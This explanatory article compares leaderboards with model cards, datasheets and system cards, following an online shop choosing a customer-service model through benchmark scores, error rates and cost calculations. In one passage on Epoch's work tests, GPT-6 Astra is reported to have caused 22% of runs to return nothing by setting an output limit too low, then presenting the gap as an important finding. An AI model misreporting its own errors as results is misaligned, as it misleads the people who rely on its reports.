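# Model cards and datasheets as supplements to leaderboards

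## What leaderboards, model cards and datasheets are

A leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A model card is a document that describes one trained model's intended use, measured performance and limits. A datasheet is a document about one dataset that explains why and how its creators made it, what it contains, how others may use it and who maintains it. Ranks appeal to readers largely because they are quick to read, but they leave out information that model cards and datasheets have room to include.

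Suppose an online shop wants an AI customer service tool that can answer questions about orders, change delivery addresses, issue refunds and pass urgent cases to staff. One employee, the buyer, has to choose the model behind it. A leaderboard is a natural place to start, because a benchmark exists for almost exactly this work. In τ-bench (also spelled TAU-bench), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, a program simulates a customer with a request. The model being tested has to fulfil the request by conversing with the customer and operating software tools, such as a flight search. The retail tasks include cancelling orders and changing addresses.

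A leaderboard gives each model a short row. In April 2026 the software company Steel listed Claude Opus 4.5 in sixth place on a customer-service benchmark with 70.2%, and GPT-5.2 in seventh with 69.9%. Many leaderboards give little more than a model name, a benchmark name and a score. Steel adds a few words on the evaluation setup, meaning the prompt, tools, sampling settings and scoring code that produced a result. But the wording differs between the two rows, and a reader cannot tell whether the setups matched.

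*TAU-bench Retail*, a leaderboard run by Princeton University's HAL team, has more columns. It lists accuracy, the total cost of running all the tasks, the number of runs, a mark for results the team has reproduced, and the agent, which is the program around the model that lets it use tools. The agent can badly distort a score. In December 2025 the team withdrew one agent's results from a related leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, because the agent's demonstration file contained examples from the test.

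Deployment-relevant metrics are measurements that bear on whether a model will serve a given use, such as cost, latency (the wait for a reply) and the error rate for one group of customers. The buyer also needs to know whether the benchmark resembles the job. In March 2026 Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, released a variant in which the agent must look up the rules in a knowledge base. The best model at the time passed 25.5% of those tasks on the first try, while leading models routinely passed 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. The lower score is more relevant to a shop that keeps its refund policy in a few hundred help articles.

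### Where the documents came from

The datasheet comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply every component, however simple, with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers need this information because parts that look interchangeable often are not. For example, one idealised equation describes all capacitors, but real capacitors deviate from it in ways that are harmless in some circuits and damaging in others.

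Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, argued that datasets need the same treatment, since a flaw in the data can spread to everything developers build on it. A model is unlikely to do well in a setting that its training or test data does not match. Their best-known example came from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who had tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on as many as 33% of darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues posted a first draft on 23 March 2018 and refined it over roughly a year, with comments from researchers, product teams and lawyers. The resulting datasheet is a list of questions about a dataset, from why it was collected to how it is maintained.

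Model cards followed within months. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that developers had released models with almost no information about where the models fail, so the failures came to light only when the people affected reported them. They proposed a record of one to two pages for each released model, with fields including the model's version, intended use and caveats. The central part of the record is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting results separately for groups or conditions instead of as one average.

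In practice, some model cards are shorter than planned and others are longer. Model cards are now the main form of documentation on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, where *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found a median length of about 238 words, perhaps half a page.

### How the two fit together

A leaderboard score comes from running a model on a set of test items. A model card describes the model, while separate datasheets can describe the test items and the training data. Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards to complement datasheets and suggested publishing them together. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for software that drafts such documents, similarly treats model-level and data-level documentation as addressing two separate sources of uncertainty.

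The airline half of τ-bench shows why the buyer needs both a model card and a datasheet. On its *Benchmark* page for the original version, the HAL team warns that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, including wrong answer keys and contradictory policies. The buyer can't see these faults in a model's score, and a model card isn't the obvious place to look for them because they are in the test. A datasheet includes a question about this kind of defect.

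*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) sorts several rival formats by subject: data statements, dataset nutrition labels and data cards document data, as datasheets do, while IBM's factsheets document whole AI services. Whether anyone has completed the document matters more to a buyer than which format it uses.

A model card should also identify the model version, meaning one exact state of the model, because a product name or a "latest" label may not specify it. One of the two sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues compares versions 1 and 5 of a program that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments that contained words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the terms much more evenly, so a card for version 1 would mislead a user of version 5.

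When a model changes, its developer can write a new card or publish an addendum, a dated supplement to the existing card. If the shop fine-tunes the model it bought, training it further on old customer chats, it creates a derivative model, which is a model made by fine-tuning, merging or compressing existing ones. The original card's measurements no longer apply to the derivative model.

### From model cards to system cards

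A system card is a developer's report on a model together with the safeguards and product around it. The shop's customers will use the model only as part of a product that also includes instructions, filters, a database and probably some human staff.

Meta developed the idea of a system card. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Procope, Cheema and colleagues pointed out that a content-ranking service chains together many models, datasets and ordinary software routines, and that documents about the separate parts do not explain the whole. Their system card opens with a diagram of the components, links to each model's card, and walks the reader through one example input. Meta published a pilot card for the ranking of posts in Instagram's feed in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022). Meta argued that the same image classifier can flag harmful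 content in one system and recommend posts in another, so people cannot learn from the classifier's card alone how a system affects them.

Developers of large general-purpose models adopted the name "system card" but shifted the emphasis from guiding readers through a product such as Instagram to reporting on safety. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 system card* (2023) covers outside testing, risks and safeguards for an image generator, and OpenAI credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration in a footnote. By 2026, the company was describing the *GPT-5.6* system card as a detailed report of its work on the models' safety risks before deployment.

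These reports are long. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists sections up to page 210, and *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the card for the preceding pair at 319 pages. The Fable 5.1 card also shows why the system matters. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to vetted people and organisations. Some evaluations used one configuration and some the other, and Anthropic marks which. The shop can buy only Fable 5.1, so its buyer has to check which configuration each result came from.

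A document's title is a poor guide to its contents, though. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating the model card as a subsection of the system card, or as a linked document. It also found that companies package similar material differently: OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards, Microsoft issues "Transparency Notes" and Google relies mainly on model cards.

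Google DeepMind calls model cards "simple, structured overviews" on its *Model cards* page. Its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) card, for example, gives prices, scores beside those of competitors, a paragraph on known limitations and a summary of safety tests. It refers the reader to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the architecture, the training data and the rules on acceptable use.

### Who reads them, and to decide what

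Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who create or use datasets. Creators are meant to read the questions before they collect any data, while they can still change their plans. Users have to decide whether a dataset suits their task. The shop could be both a user and a creator, since if it fine-tunes a model on old chats, it has created a dataset that contains customers' names and complaints.

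Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for a wider readership. Model developers use them to compare their results with others' and decide how to train their own systems. Software developers use them to decide how to design a product around a model's predictions. An organisation such as the shop uses them to decide whether to adopt the model, so it needs to know whether customer service is an intended use, how often the model makes mistakes and for whom. Sidhpurwala and colleagues add the decision of where in the process a person should check the output. They also note that procurement and legal staff need to know where the data came from to judge whether its use is lawful.

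Regulators and other policymakers need to know how a system can fail in ways that affect people, and what to require of it. The people affected usually have the least say in which system is chosen, even though they have the most at stake. A customer who has been refused a refund by the tool might use a card to understand how the model works or to seek a remedy. One document is unlikely to serve that customer and a machine-learning engineer equally well, and Meta concedes that the various formats are meant for different audiences.

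All these readers depend on the honesty of the card's writer, who is normally the model's developer. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. They saw cards as one tool among several, alongside audits by outsiders.

### Counting errors

Model cards use a few terms to report errors. Suppose the shop's tool has to flag urgent messages, such as a report of a stolen card, so that staff see them at once. The buyer tests it on 1,000 past messages that staff have sorted by hand.

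| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the message | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of true cases in the material (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Recall is the share of true cases that the model finds (80 of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct (80 of 170, or about 47%). The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model wrongly flags (90 of 900, or 10%). People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the model flags only 10% of the harmless messages, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because harmless messages are much more common. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the model sorts correctly, is 89%, slightly below the 90% that a tool would score if it never flagged anything.

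Precision depends on the base rate as well as on the model:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 2% of the shop's messages are urgent in an ordinary week, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision drops to 0.016 ÷ 0.114, or about 14%. Staff would open about seven flagged messages for each urgent one. The buyer therefore cannot apply the precision from a developer's test to the shop without knowing the base rate in each.

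Most such models produce a score, and an output counts as positive if its score is above the decision threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed cases. Suppose a higher threshold reduces the flagged messages to 60 urgent ones and 27 harmless ones. Precision rises to 69% and the false positive rate falls to 3%, but recall falls to 60%, and 40 urgent messages go unflagged instead of 20.

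People can disagree about which type of error is worse. In surveillance, Mitchell and colleagues note, the operators want few missed detections, while the people being watched want few false ones. They recommend that a card list all the error rates and state which ones the developers prioritized. Their other sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists the error rates at a threshold of 0.5. Overall, every type of error lay between 4% and 14%, but the results were less even across age and gender. A much larger share of the "smiling" calls were wrong for older men than for any other group, and the program missed a larger share of men's real smiles than women's. Mitchell and colleagues suggested limiting the program to uses where finding a smile matters more than ruling one out, such as picking the fun moments from a set of photographs.

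## What a single ranking leaves out

A leaderboard ranks models by a single number, usually accuracy or an average of several accuracy scores. A shop choosing a customer service tool also cares about the price of each conversation, how long customers wait, and the damage when the tool gets a refund wrong. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) uses the economic concept of utility to work out where a leaderboard's ranking differs from a buyer's preferences.

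### The leaderboard as a consumer

Economists call the benefit that a consumer gets from a good its utility, and they sometimes put a number on it. Someone might value two apples at 10 and an orange at 8. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat people who use language models as consumers of models, and then treat the leaderboard as a consumer too. They admit that this is an odd way to describe an inanimate list, which looks more like a product than a customer. But it gives them two functions to compare:

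leaderboard's utility = f(rank)

user's utility = g(accuracy, cost, speed, robustness and so on)

If a leaderboard were a perfect guide for users, f and g would be identical. Nobody knows their exact shapes, and g differs from one user to the next. The argument needs only the weak assumption that f never falls when a model's rank improves, and that g never falls when one of its inputs improves and the others stay the same.

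Accuracy affects f only through rank, so f rises only when an improvement lifts a model past a competitor. A user, however, gets some benefit from every extra correct answer. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple programs score 78% and 81% and the best model scores 92%. Plenty of users might welcome a small, fast model that scored about 85%, but the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build one. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to the leaderboard for SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where most of the entries were large models that scored above 85%. This is consistent with their argument but doesn't prove it, since researchers had other reasons to build large models in those years.

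Cost doesn't enter f. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky use the term for anything a user has to give up to run a model, such as memory, energy or time. Their example is GPT-3, which set records on several tasks in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's restricted access programme, so its record scores were worth nothing to many users. Developers still built more efficient models, such as DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT that was 40% smaller and 60% faster and kept 97% of its language understanding. Users pay for computing power, so developers have a reason to make models efficient whatever the leaderboard shows. The complaint is therefore only that the ranking doesn't add to that incentive or help users find the efficient models.

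The problem has continued since GPT-3. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index, a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. O'Shei (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that the model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and took more than four minutes to begin answering. That is too long for a customer asking a chatbot where a parcel is. O'Shei thinks the model suits overnight work such as sifting legal documents, where it can take a long time and still cost less than lawyers.

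Robustness, the last item in the critique, is how well a model holds up when its inputs differ from those in the test. The inputs may be deliberately misleading, concern an unfamiliar subject, or come from a group of people the test barely covers. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention SQuAD, a reading test whose creators added unanswerable questions in version 2.0 because existing systems could not reliably decline to answer. Rankings on the first version did not reveal this fault. The shop would run into it when a customer asked about a discount that doesn't exist.

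Parts of the critique do not apply to some leaderboards. The StereoSet leaderboard ranks models by how free of bias they are, and the SNLI leaderboard lists each model's size, although size does not affect the ranking.

### Letting each reader re-rank

Users want different things, so no single ranking can suit them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend that leaderboards require every entrant to report model size, training time, latency and energy use, and that each reader choose how to weight these figures. A web page could re-sort the models when the reader changes the weights, and could also hide models above a certain size. If the required figures also included accuracy for the worst-served group, developers would have a reason to improve it.

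Other researchers had suggested that developers publish such figures voluntarily, but a developer with a slow, expensive model has little reason to do so unless required to. Conferences could require them, but developers often submit a model to a leaderboard before they submit a paper to a conference.

Recent figures from Amazon show how re-ranking would work. On 1 December 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published results from an in-house coding test called AI SWE (Amazon, 2026). Amazon gives the cost and time per task for Ergo and for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports a comparison by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, in which Ergo was about 3.5 times as fast as Claude Opus 5.5 at a tenth of the cost. The last row below estimates Opus 5.5's figures by multiplying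 Ergo's time by 3.5 and its cost by 10.

| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergo | 65.4% | $1.41 | 14.3 minutes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 58.6% | $1.58 | 21.7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.3% | about $14 | about 50 minutes |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is worse than Ergo in every column, so no choice of weights can put it first. A reader who needs each task done within 20 minutes can only use Ergo. For everyone else, the choice between Ergo and Opus 5.5 depends on how many dollars an extra percentage point is worth to them.

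Most people would find it hard to choose that weight directly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest asking users questions about money, such as how much they would pay to cut a delay from 200 milliseconds to 100. Another option is to infer the weights from the models people already use, though companies seldom publish usage figures, and people often choose without knowing all the facts. For a business, the simplest method is probably to estimate what a failure costs.

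### When the cheaper model costs less

Set the price of one task on Opus 5.5 at 1, so that Ergo's price is 0.1. Let c be the cost of a failed task in the same units, including the time to spot the fault, the time to redo the work and any compensation. With the pass rates rounded to 65% and 85%, the average total cost per task is:

Ergo: 0.1 + 0.35c

Opus 5.5: 1 + 0.15c

The totals are equal when 0.2c = 0.9, which gives c = 4.5. Below that, Ergo costs less overall, and above it Opus 5.5 does. In dollars, the break-even point is about $63. For a developer whose time costs $100 an hour, that is about 38 minutes of repair work per failure. The same calculation works for any two models:

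break-even cost of a failure = difference in price ÷ difference in pass rate

Ranking these two models by pass rate alone puts them in the right order only if each failure costs the user more than $63.

The calculation assumes that each task gets one attempt, every failure costs the same, every pass is equally good, waiting costs nothing, and Amazon's pass rates and price ratio hold for the user's own work. Few of these assumptions are likely to be exactly true.

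Counting waiting time would help Ergo, which finished in less than a third of the time. The user could also allow a second attempt, running every task on Ergo, checking the result and sending only the failures to Opus 5.5. The two models would then cost an average of 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 per task, plus the price of the check. If Opus 5.5 still passes everything it would have passed at the first attempt, no more than 15% of tasks fail. The combination then beats Opus 5.5 alone for every value of c, provided that the check costs less than 0.55, or just under $8. The real margin is probably smaller, because the tasks that Ergo fails are likely to be long ones that cost more than average on Opus 5.5. The check also has to be reliable. A coding team may have good enough automated tests, but the shop may learn of a wrong refund only when the customer complains. O'Shei recommends the same approach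 for Fable 5.2, with cheaper models doing the work until they get stuck.

The price ratio varies between jobs. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien, a software developer, describes running one podcast transcript through the same set of AI agents once with each model. Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on a charge that Bien could not see, so the ratio was between three and five instead of the ten in Amazon's test. Ergo's list price is a quarter of Opus 5.5's for input and about a seventh for output. To reach a tenth of the cost in Amazon's test, Ergo presumably used fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which providers bill, but in Bien's run it produced 23% more. If the pass rates stayed the same, a ratio of three to five would lower the break-even point moderately, from 4.5 to between 3.3 and 4.

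Bien's trial is stronger evidence against the assumption that all passes are equally good. Both models finished the job, so a pass-or-fail test would have scored them the same. But Opus 5.5 returned 32 verified links and Ergo returned 20. Opus 5.5 also asked whether to leave out a personal topic the guest had raised, while Ergo included it without asking. Bien judged the difference worth the extra money. With only one run per model, the trial can't show how often either would behave that way.

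The result depends most on the choice of test. In the next table, Ergo's price stays at a tenth of Opus 5.5's, and the pass rates come from four of the tests Amazon ran on both models.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Ergo costs less overall if c is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (in-house coding test) | 65.4% | 85.3% | below 4.5 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (in-house test) | 20.5% | 60.1% | below 2.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (public science test) | 21.3% | 61.2% | below 2.3 |
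| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2% | 71.3% | any amount |

On DeepSWE, Ergo is cheaper and slightly more accurate than Opus 5.5, so a buyer has no reason to choose Opus 5.5 based on that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench Science, the break-even point is half what it is on AI SWE. A buyer who reads only one of these rows could choose the wrong model, and none of the rows covers customer service.

### High on an index, below standard at work

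Combining many benchmarks into an index might seem to solve this problem. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also tests models on its own employees' work, so a model's index score can be compared with its results on that work.

The work tests take more effort than an ordinary benchmark. In October 2026 Epoch gave six models 11 tasks. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Each model had to gather the background itself and use software tools. Graders marked the output against the requirements Epoch applies to its human staff, and a score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

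In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including those two. None of the six met the employee standard either, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index.

Hong and colleagues offer some reasons why models' benchmark scores don't match their performance on useful work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, not by what a job requires. They favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. In October the models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on output length that was too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important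 finding about those models.

A score of 65% on these tasks is also less useful than it sounds. Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if a person had submitted it, and someone still has to find and fix the mistakes. A user's benefit may therefore not follow the smooth curve that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky drew. It may rise little until the output is good enough to use unchecked, and then rise a lot at once. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step. So a user's benefit can jump too, but it jumps when a model meets the user's own standard, not when it overtakes a competitor.

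Epoch's results call for some caution. In a round of 11 tasks, a model that goes from zero to full marks on one task gains nine points if every task counts equally. The tasks also come from a single research organisation, whose staff wrote the standard. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is another attempt to measure valuable work, and it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) nevertheless called Astra bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 "smart but expensive". They deliberately picked 11 fields in which they expect the best models to matter most. These include chip design and quantitative trading, but not retail.

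On Epoch's index too, an overall lead can hide a weakness in one subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The shop's buyer can't learn from any of these results how well a model handles refunds. When two models are close on an index, it makes sense to try both on some of the shop's own conversations.

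### Would more columns be enough?

One response to these omissions is to add leaderboard columns for price, speed, robustness and each subject, which researchers and companies have already tried.

The best-known early attempt was HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University released in 2022. They ran 30 language models on 16 core tasks and, where they could, measured seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Before HELM, the average model had published results on under 18% of those tasks, and the team raised that to 96%. HELM addressed much of Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's complaint about missing statistics, but it still summarised its results with a "mean win rate", the share of comparisons with other models that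 a model won. A narrow win counted as much as a wide one, and a model's figure could change just because another model was added.

Artificial Analysis runs a current equivalent. Its tables list scores beside prices and speeds, and they can give the same model a separate row for each reasoning-effort setting, as its *Claude Opus 5 vs Nova 2.0 Lite* shows. This helps buyers, since a model at maximum effort can be far too slow for a chat window. The company also publishes indexes for particular fields, but four of the five tests in its legal index, including one on banking, are also in its healthcare index. A hospital or law firm that relied on the column heading might expect a more specialised measure.

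Better columns could fill some of the gaps in a leaderboard. They work well for anything a tester can measure the same way for every model, such as price per token, speed on a named service, accuracy in Spanish or the error rate for one group, but badly for information that takes a different form for each model or depends on the reader.

For example, a single ranking leaves out the conditions that developers often attach to a model's intended use. A leaderboard column could record that Ergo has open weights, but a company that plans to offer the model as a service needs more detail. According to The Rundown AI, such a company must first reach a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates have had gross revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months. An acceptable use policy also applies. A leaderboard that included all these terms would be reproducing part of a model card.

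Known limits are also hard to tabulate because many of them surface in one model before anyone has tested the others. GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the output limit is easy to describe in a sentence, and a researcher planning to use the model for experiments would want to know about it, but no leaderboard had a column for it. Once someone has written down such a fault, a tester can turn it into a benchmark and run it on every model, as the creators of SQuAD did with unanswerable questions. Good model cards could therefore suggest new columns for leaderboards.

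Neither a card nor a leaderboard can measure local conditions, though a card can state the conditions under which its figures hold. AWS advertises more than 400 output tokens per second for Ergo on its own service, and The Rundown AI warns that companies running the model elsewhere should measure the speed on their own hardware. Only the shop knows how many of its messages are urgent, which determines the precision it will get. Only the shop can estimate c, which may range from a few cents for a misspelt reply to hundreds of dollars for a refund sent to a thief.

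### What a leaderboard does better

A good leaderboard is better than model cards for comparing models, because one tester can run every model on the same items with the same setup. Ten cards from ten developers reflect each developer's own choice of benchmark, prompt and scoring rule, and may have no metric in common.

Amazon says that Ergo ranks first among American open-weight models on all seven coding benchmarks it reports. That is a strong result, but Amazon chose the benchmarks, and limiting the comparison to American models leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Ergo on several of them. Some rows also combine Amazon's own runs with results from independent leaderboards, which Amazon marks with a dagger. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Opus 5.5's 65.2% comes from an outside leaderboard and Ergo's 46.2% comes from Amazon, so differences in setup could explain some of the gap. AutomationBench-AA,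 a test of office automation, avoids this problem because every figure in its row comes from the same independent leaderboard. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 73.3 on it, Ergo 70.0 and Opus 5.5 69.5.

Amazon's in-house tests are harder to judge. Amazon kept the tasks out of Ergo's training data and argues that this makes them the most objective measure of how the model will do on customers' problems. Secrecy protects against training to the test, a weakness of public benchmarks. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks happen to suit Ergo, and Amazon has a conflict of interest because it wrote the tasks and sells the model. An independent tester with private tasks would give buyers the same protection without that conflict.

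A leaderboard's operator also has some power over developers that the reader of a card lacks. A developer can release a model with a field of its card left blank, but an operator can refuse to list the model until the developer fills in every column. The operator could also require a completed model card and link to it from the model's row. The shop's buyer could then use the columns to narrow dozens of models down to three or four, and read the cards for those.

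## Filling in a model card

Mitchell and colleagues divided the model card into nine parts: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. They expected writers to adapt the list to the model and its readers. Their card for the smile detector is a good example for learning the template, partly because some entries are much better than others.

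### Model details and intended use

The first part identifies the model. Readers need it to check that they have the right card, to match known bugs to versions, and to see who might have a conflict of interest. The smile card lists the developers (researchers at Google and the University of Toronto), the year (2018), the version (1) and the model type, a convolutional neural network, a common design for image recognition. The developers first trained it to recognise faces and then to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones.

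The template also has fields for a licence and a contact address, but the smile card leaves both out. A company that wanted to build the detector into an app could not tell from the card whether it had permission or whom to ask. Filling in these fields would not reveal proprietary training methods, which Mitchell and colleagues did not want this part of the card to force developers to disclose.

The intended use entry helps a reader decide whether to keep reading. The smile card lists applications such as drawing cartoon smiles on photographs, describing pictures to blind people, and finding the smiling photographs in a collection. According to the card, the developers had younger audiences in mind, which is useful to know given how often the detector was wrong about older men. An entry such as "for research and commercial use" would be uninformative because it fits almost any model.

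### Saying what the model is not for

The intended use section includes a field for out-of-scope uses, which Mitchell and colleagues modelled on the warning labels on food and toys. They advise writers to consider related tasks that people might try and other technology that people might confuse with the model. The smile card rules out emotion detection and explains that the people who labelled the photographs judged how a face looked, not what the person felt. A hotel chain hoping to measure its guests' happiness would learn that the detector is unsuitable. Readers can also apply this explanation to uses the writer never thought of, such as spotting sarcasm.

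Mitchell and colleagues give two more sample entries. One is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens", which an engineer could enforce with a line of code. The other limits a model to black-and-white images and refers readers with colour images to a different model. Their card for the toxicity classifier excludes fully automated moderation, which is a condition on how people build the product rather than on its inputs.

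A phrase like "not for high-stakes use" leaves readers to decide what counts as high stakes, and most will decide that their own project doesn't. The table shows how the online shop's developers could improve three such entries in a card for their tool that flags urgent messages.

| Vague entry | Entry a reader can act on |
|---|---|
| Not for high-stakes decisions | Do not freeze an account because of a flag alone. In testing, 53% of flags were wrong. Have a member of staff read the message first. |
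| May struggle with short messages | Do not use on messages of fewer than five words, because the test contained none. Send them straight to staff. |
| Works best in English | Use on English messages only, because the developers tested no other language. Send the rest to the multilingual team. |

### Factors and metrics

Factors are the groups and conditions that could change a model's performance. They include the people in the data, recording instruments such as cameras and microphones, and environmental conditions such as poor light. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to list both the factors that probably matter and the factors they tested, and to explain any difference between the two lists.

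The smile card's first list includes gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Its second list has only gender and age, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the others. Outside annotators had guessed gender and age from appearance, so "older men" means people who looked to them like older men. If the card had only the second list, a reader could not tell whether the developers had ruled out lighting or never checked it.

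The metrics part helps a reader work out which mistakes a model will make and how much they matter for a given use. The smile card reports four error rates. It defines the last two in one convoluted sentence that a reader could easily get backwards, so printing the fractions is safer. The last column applies the fractions to the shop's 1,000 test messages.

| Error rate | Smile detector | Urgent messages |
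|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Unsmiling faces that it calls smiling ÷ all unsmiling faces | 90 ÷ 900 = 10% |
| False negative rate | Smiling faces that it misses ÷ all smiling faces | 20 ÷ 100 = 20% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong "smiling" calls ÷ all "smiling" calls | 90 ÷ 170 = 53% |
| False omission rate | Wrong "not smiling" calls ÷ all "not smiling" calls | 20 ÷ 830 = 2.4% |

The first two rates matter most to the people a model judges, and the last two to someone deciding whether to believe an output. Some definitions of fairness also use these rates. A model satisfies "equality of opportunity" if its false negative rate is the same for every group, and "equality of odds" if its false positive rate is also the same for every group.

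A writer should also give the decision threshold and the reason for it. The smile card uses 0.5 because all four overall error rates then fall within the same range. That range is fairly wide (its top is more than three times its bottom), but readers at least learn that the threshold was a choice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a slider to online cards so readers can see the error rates at other thresholds. Readers would learn very little from "Accuracy: 92%" without a threshold or a breakdown of errors.

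The smile card's results also have 95% confidence intervals, which the developers calculated by bootstrap resampling. A computer picks photographs at random from the test set, putting each one back before picking the next, until it has a new set of the same size. It calculates the error rate on the new set and repeats the process, often a thousand times or more. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these error rates.

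Intervals matter most for small groups. If a detector makes four errors on 40 photographs, its error rate is 10% and the interval runs from about 2.5% to 20%. If it makes 400 errors on 4,000 photographs, the rate is still 10%, but the interval runs only from about 9% to 11%.

### Evaluation data and training data

The evaluation data part helps readers judge whether the results will hold for their own material. Mitchell and colleagues ask which datasets the developers used, why they chose them and how they processed them. If testers throw out every image without a face during processing, the error rates don't measure how the model handles a user's photo of a dog.

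"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends testing on public datasets, so that other people can repeat the test, and including difficult cases as well as typical ones. For a model meant for one workplace, it suggests one test set that resembles the staff and another with people on whom the model may perform worse, such as children and the elderly.

The smile card lists the test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, which the developers say they chose as "a basic proof-of-concept". That reason should discourage anyone from treating the results as a guarantee. Celebrities are used to posing for cameras, so the detector may do worse on family snapshots. The card has no entry on processing.

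Training data suggests what kinds of examples a model may never have been trained on. The smile card's entry is again one line, naming the training portion of CelebA. Because the training and test portions come from the same collection, the test shows only how well the detector handles more photographs of the same kind. A consistent mistake in CelebA's labels would affect both training and testing, and the error rates would not reveal it.

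When the data is confidential, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the proportions of different groups in it. The shop could write "40,000 chats in English, 6% of them from business customers" without exposing anybody. Developers of large models tend to be vaguer. Anthropic describes the data for Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, gave Anthropic's training-data summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness, and found that it described only one individual dataset, Common Crawl. For the shop, the most useful detail in the Fable 5.1 entry is probably the knowledge cutoff of June 2026, because the tool will have to look up any product launched since then.

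### Results, ethics and caveats

The quantitative analyses give the model's results for each factor and then for combinations of factors, to help a reader decide whether the model works well enough for everyone who will use it. Mitchell and colleagues explain why combinations matter with a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of not hiring Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired plenty of women as secretaries and plenty of Black people in its factories, but the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men.

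Averages for men and for older people could similarly have hidden the smile detector's high false discovery rate for older men. That rate depends on the base rate, however, so it may be high because older men in CelebA smile less often. The false positive rate does not depend on the base rate, which is a good reason to report both. Mitchell and colleagues suggest training the detector further on photographs of older men.

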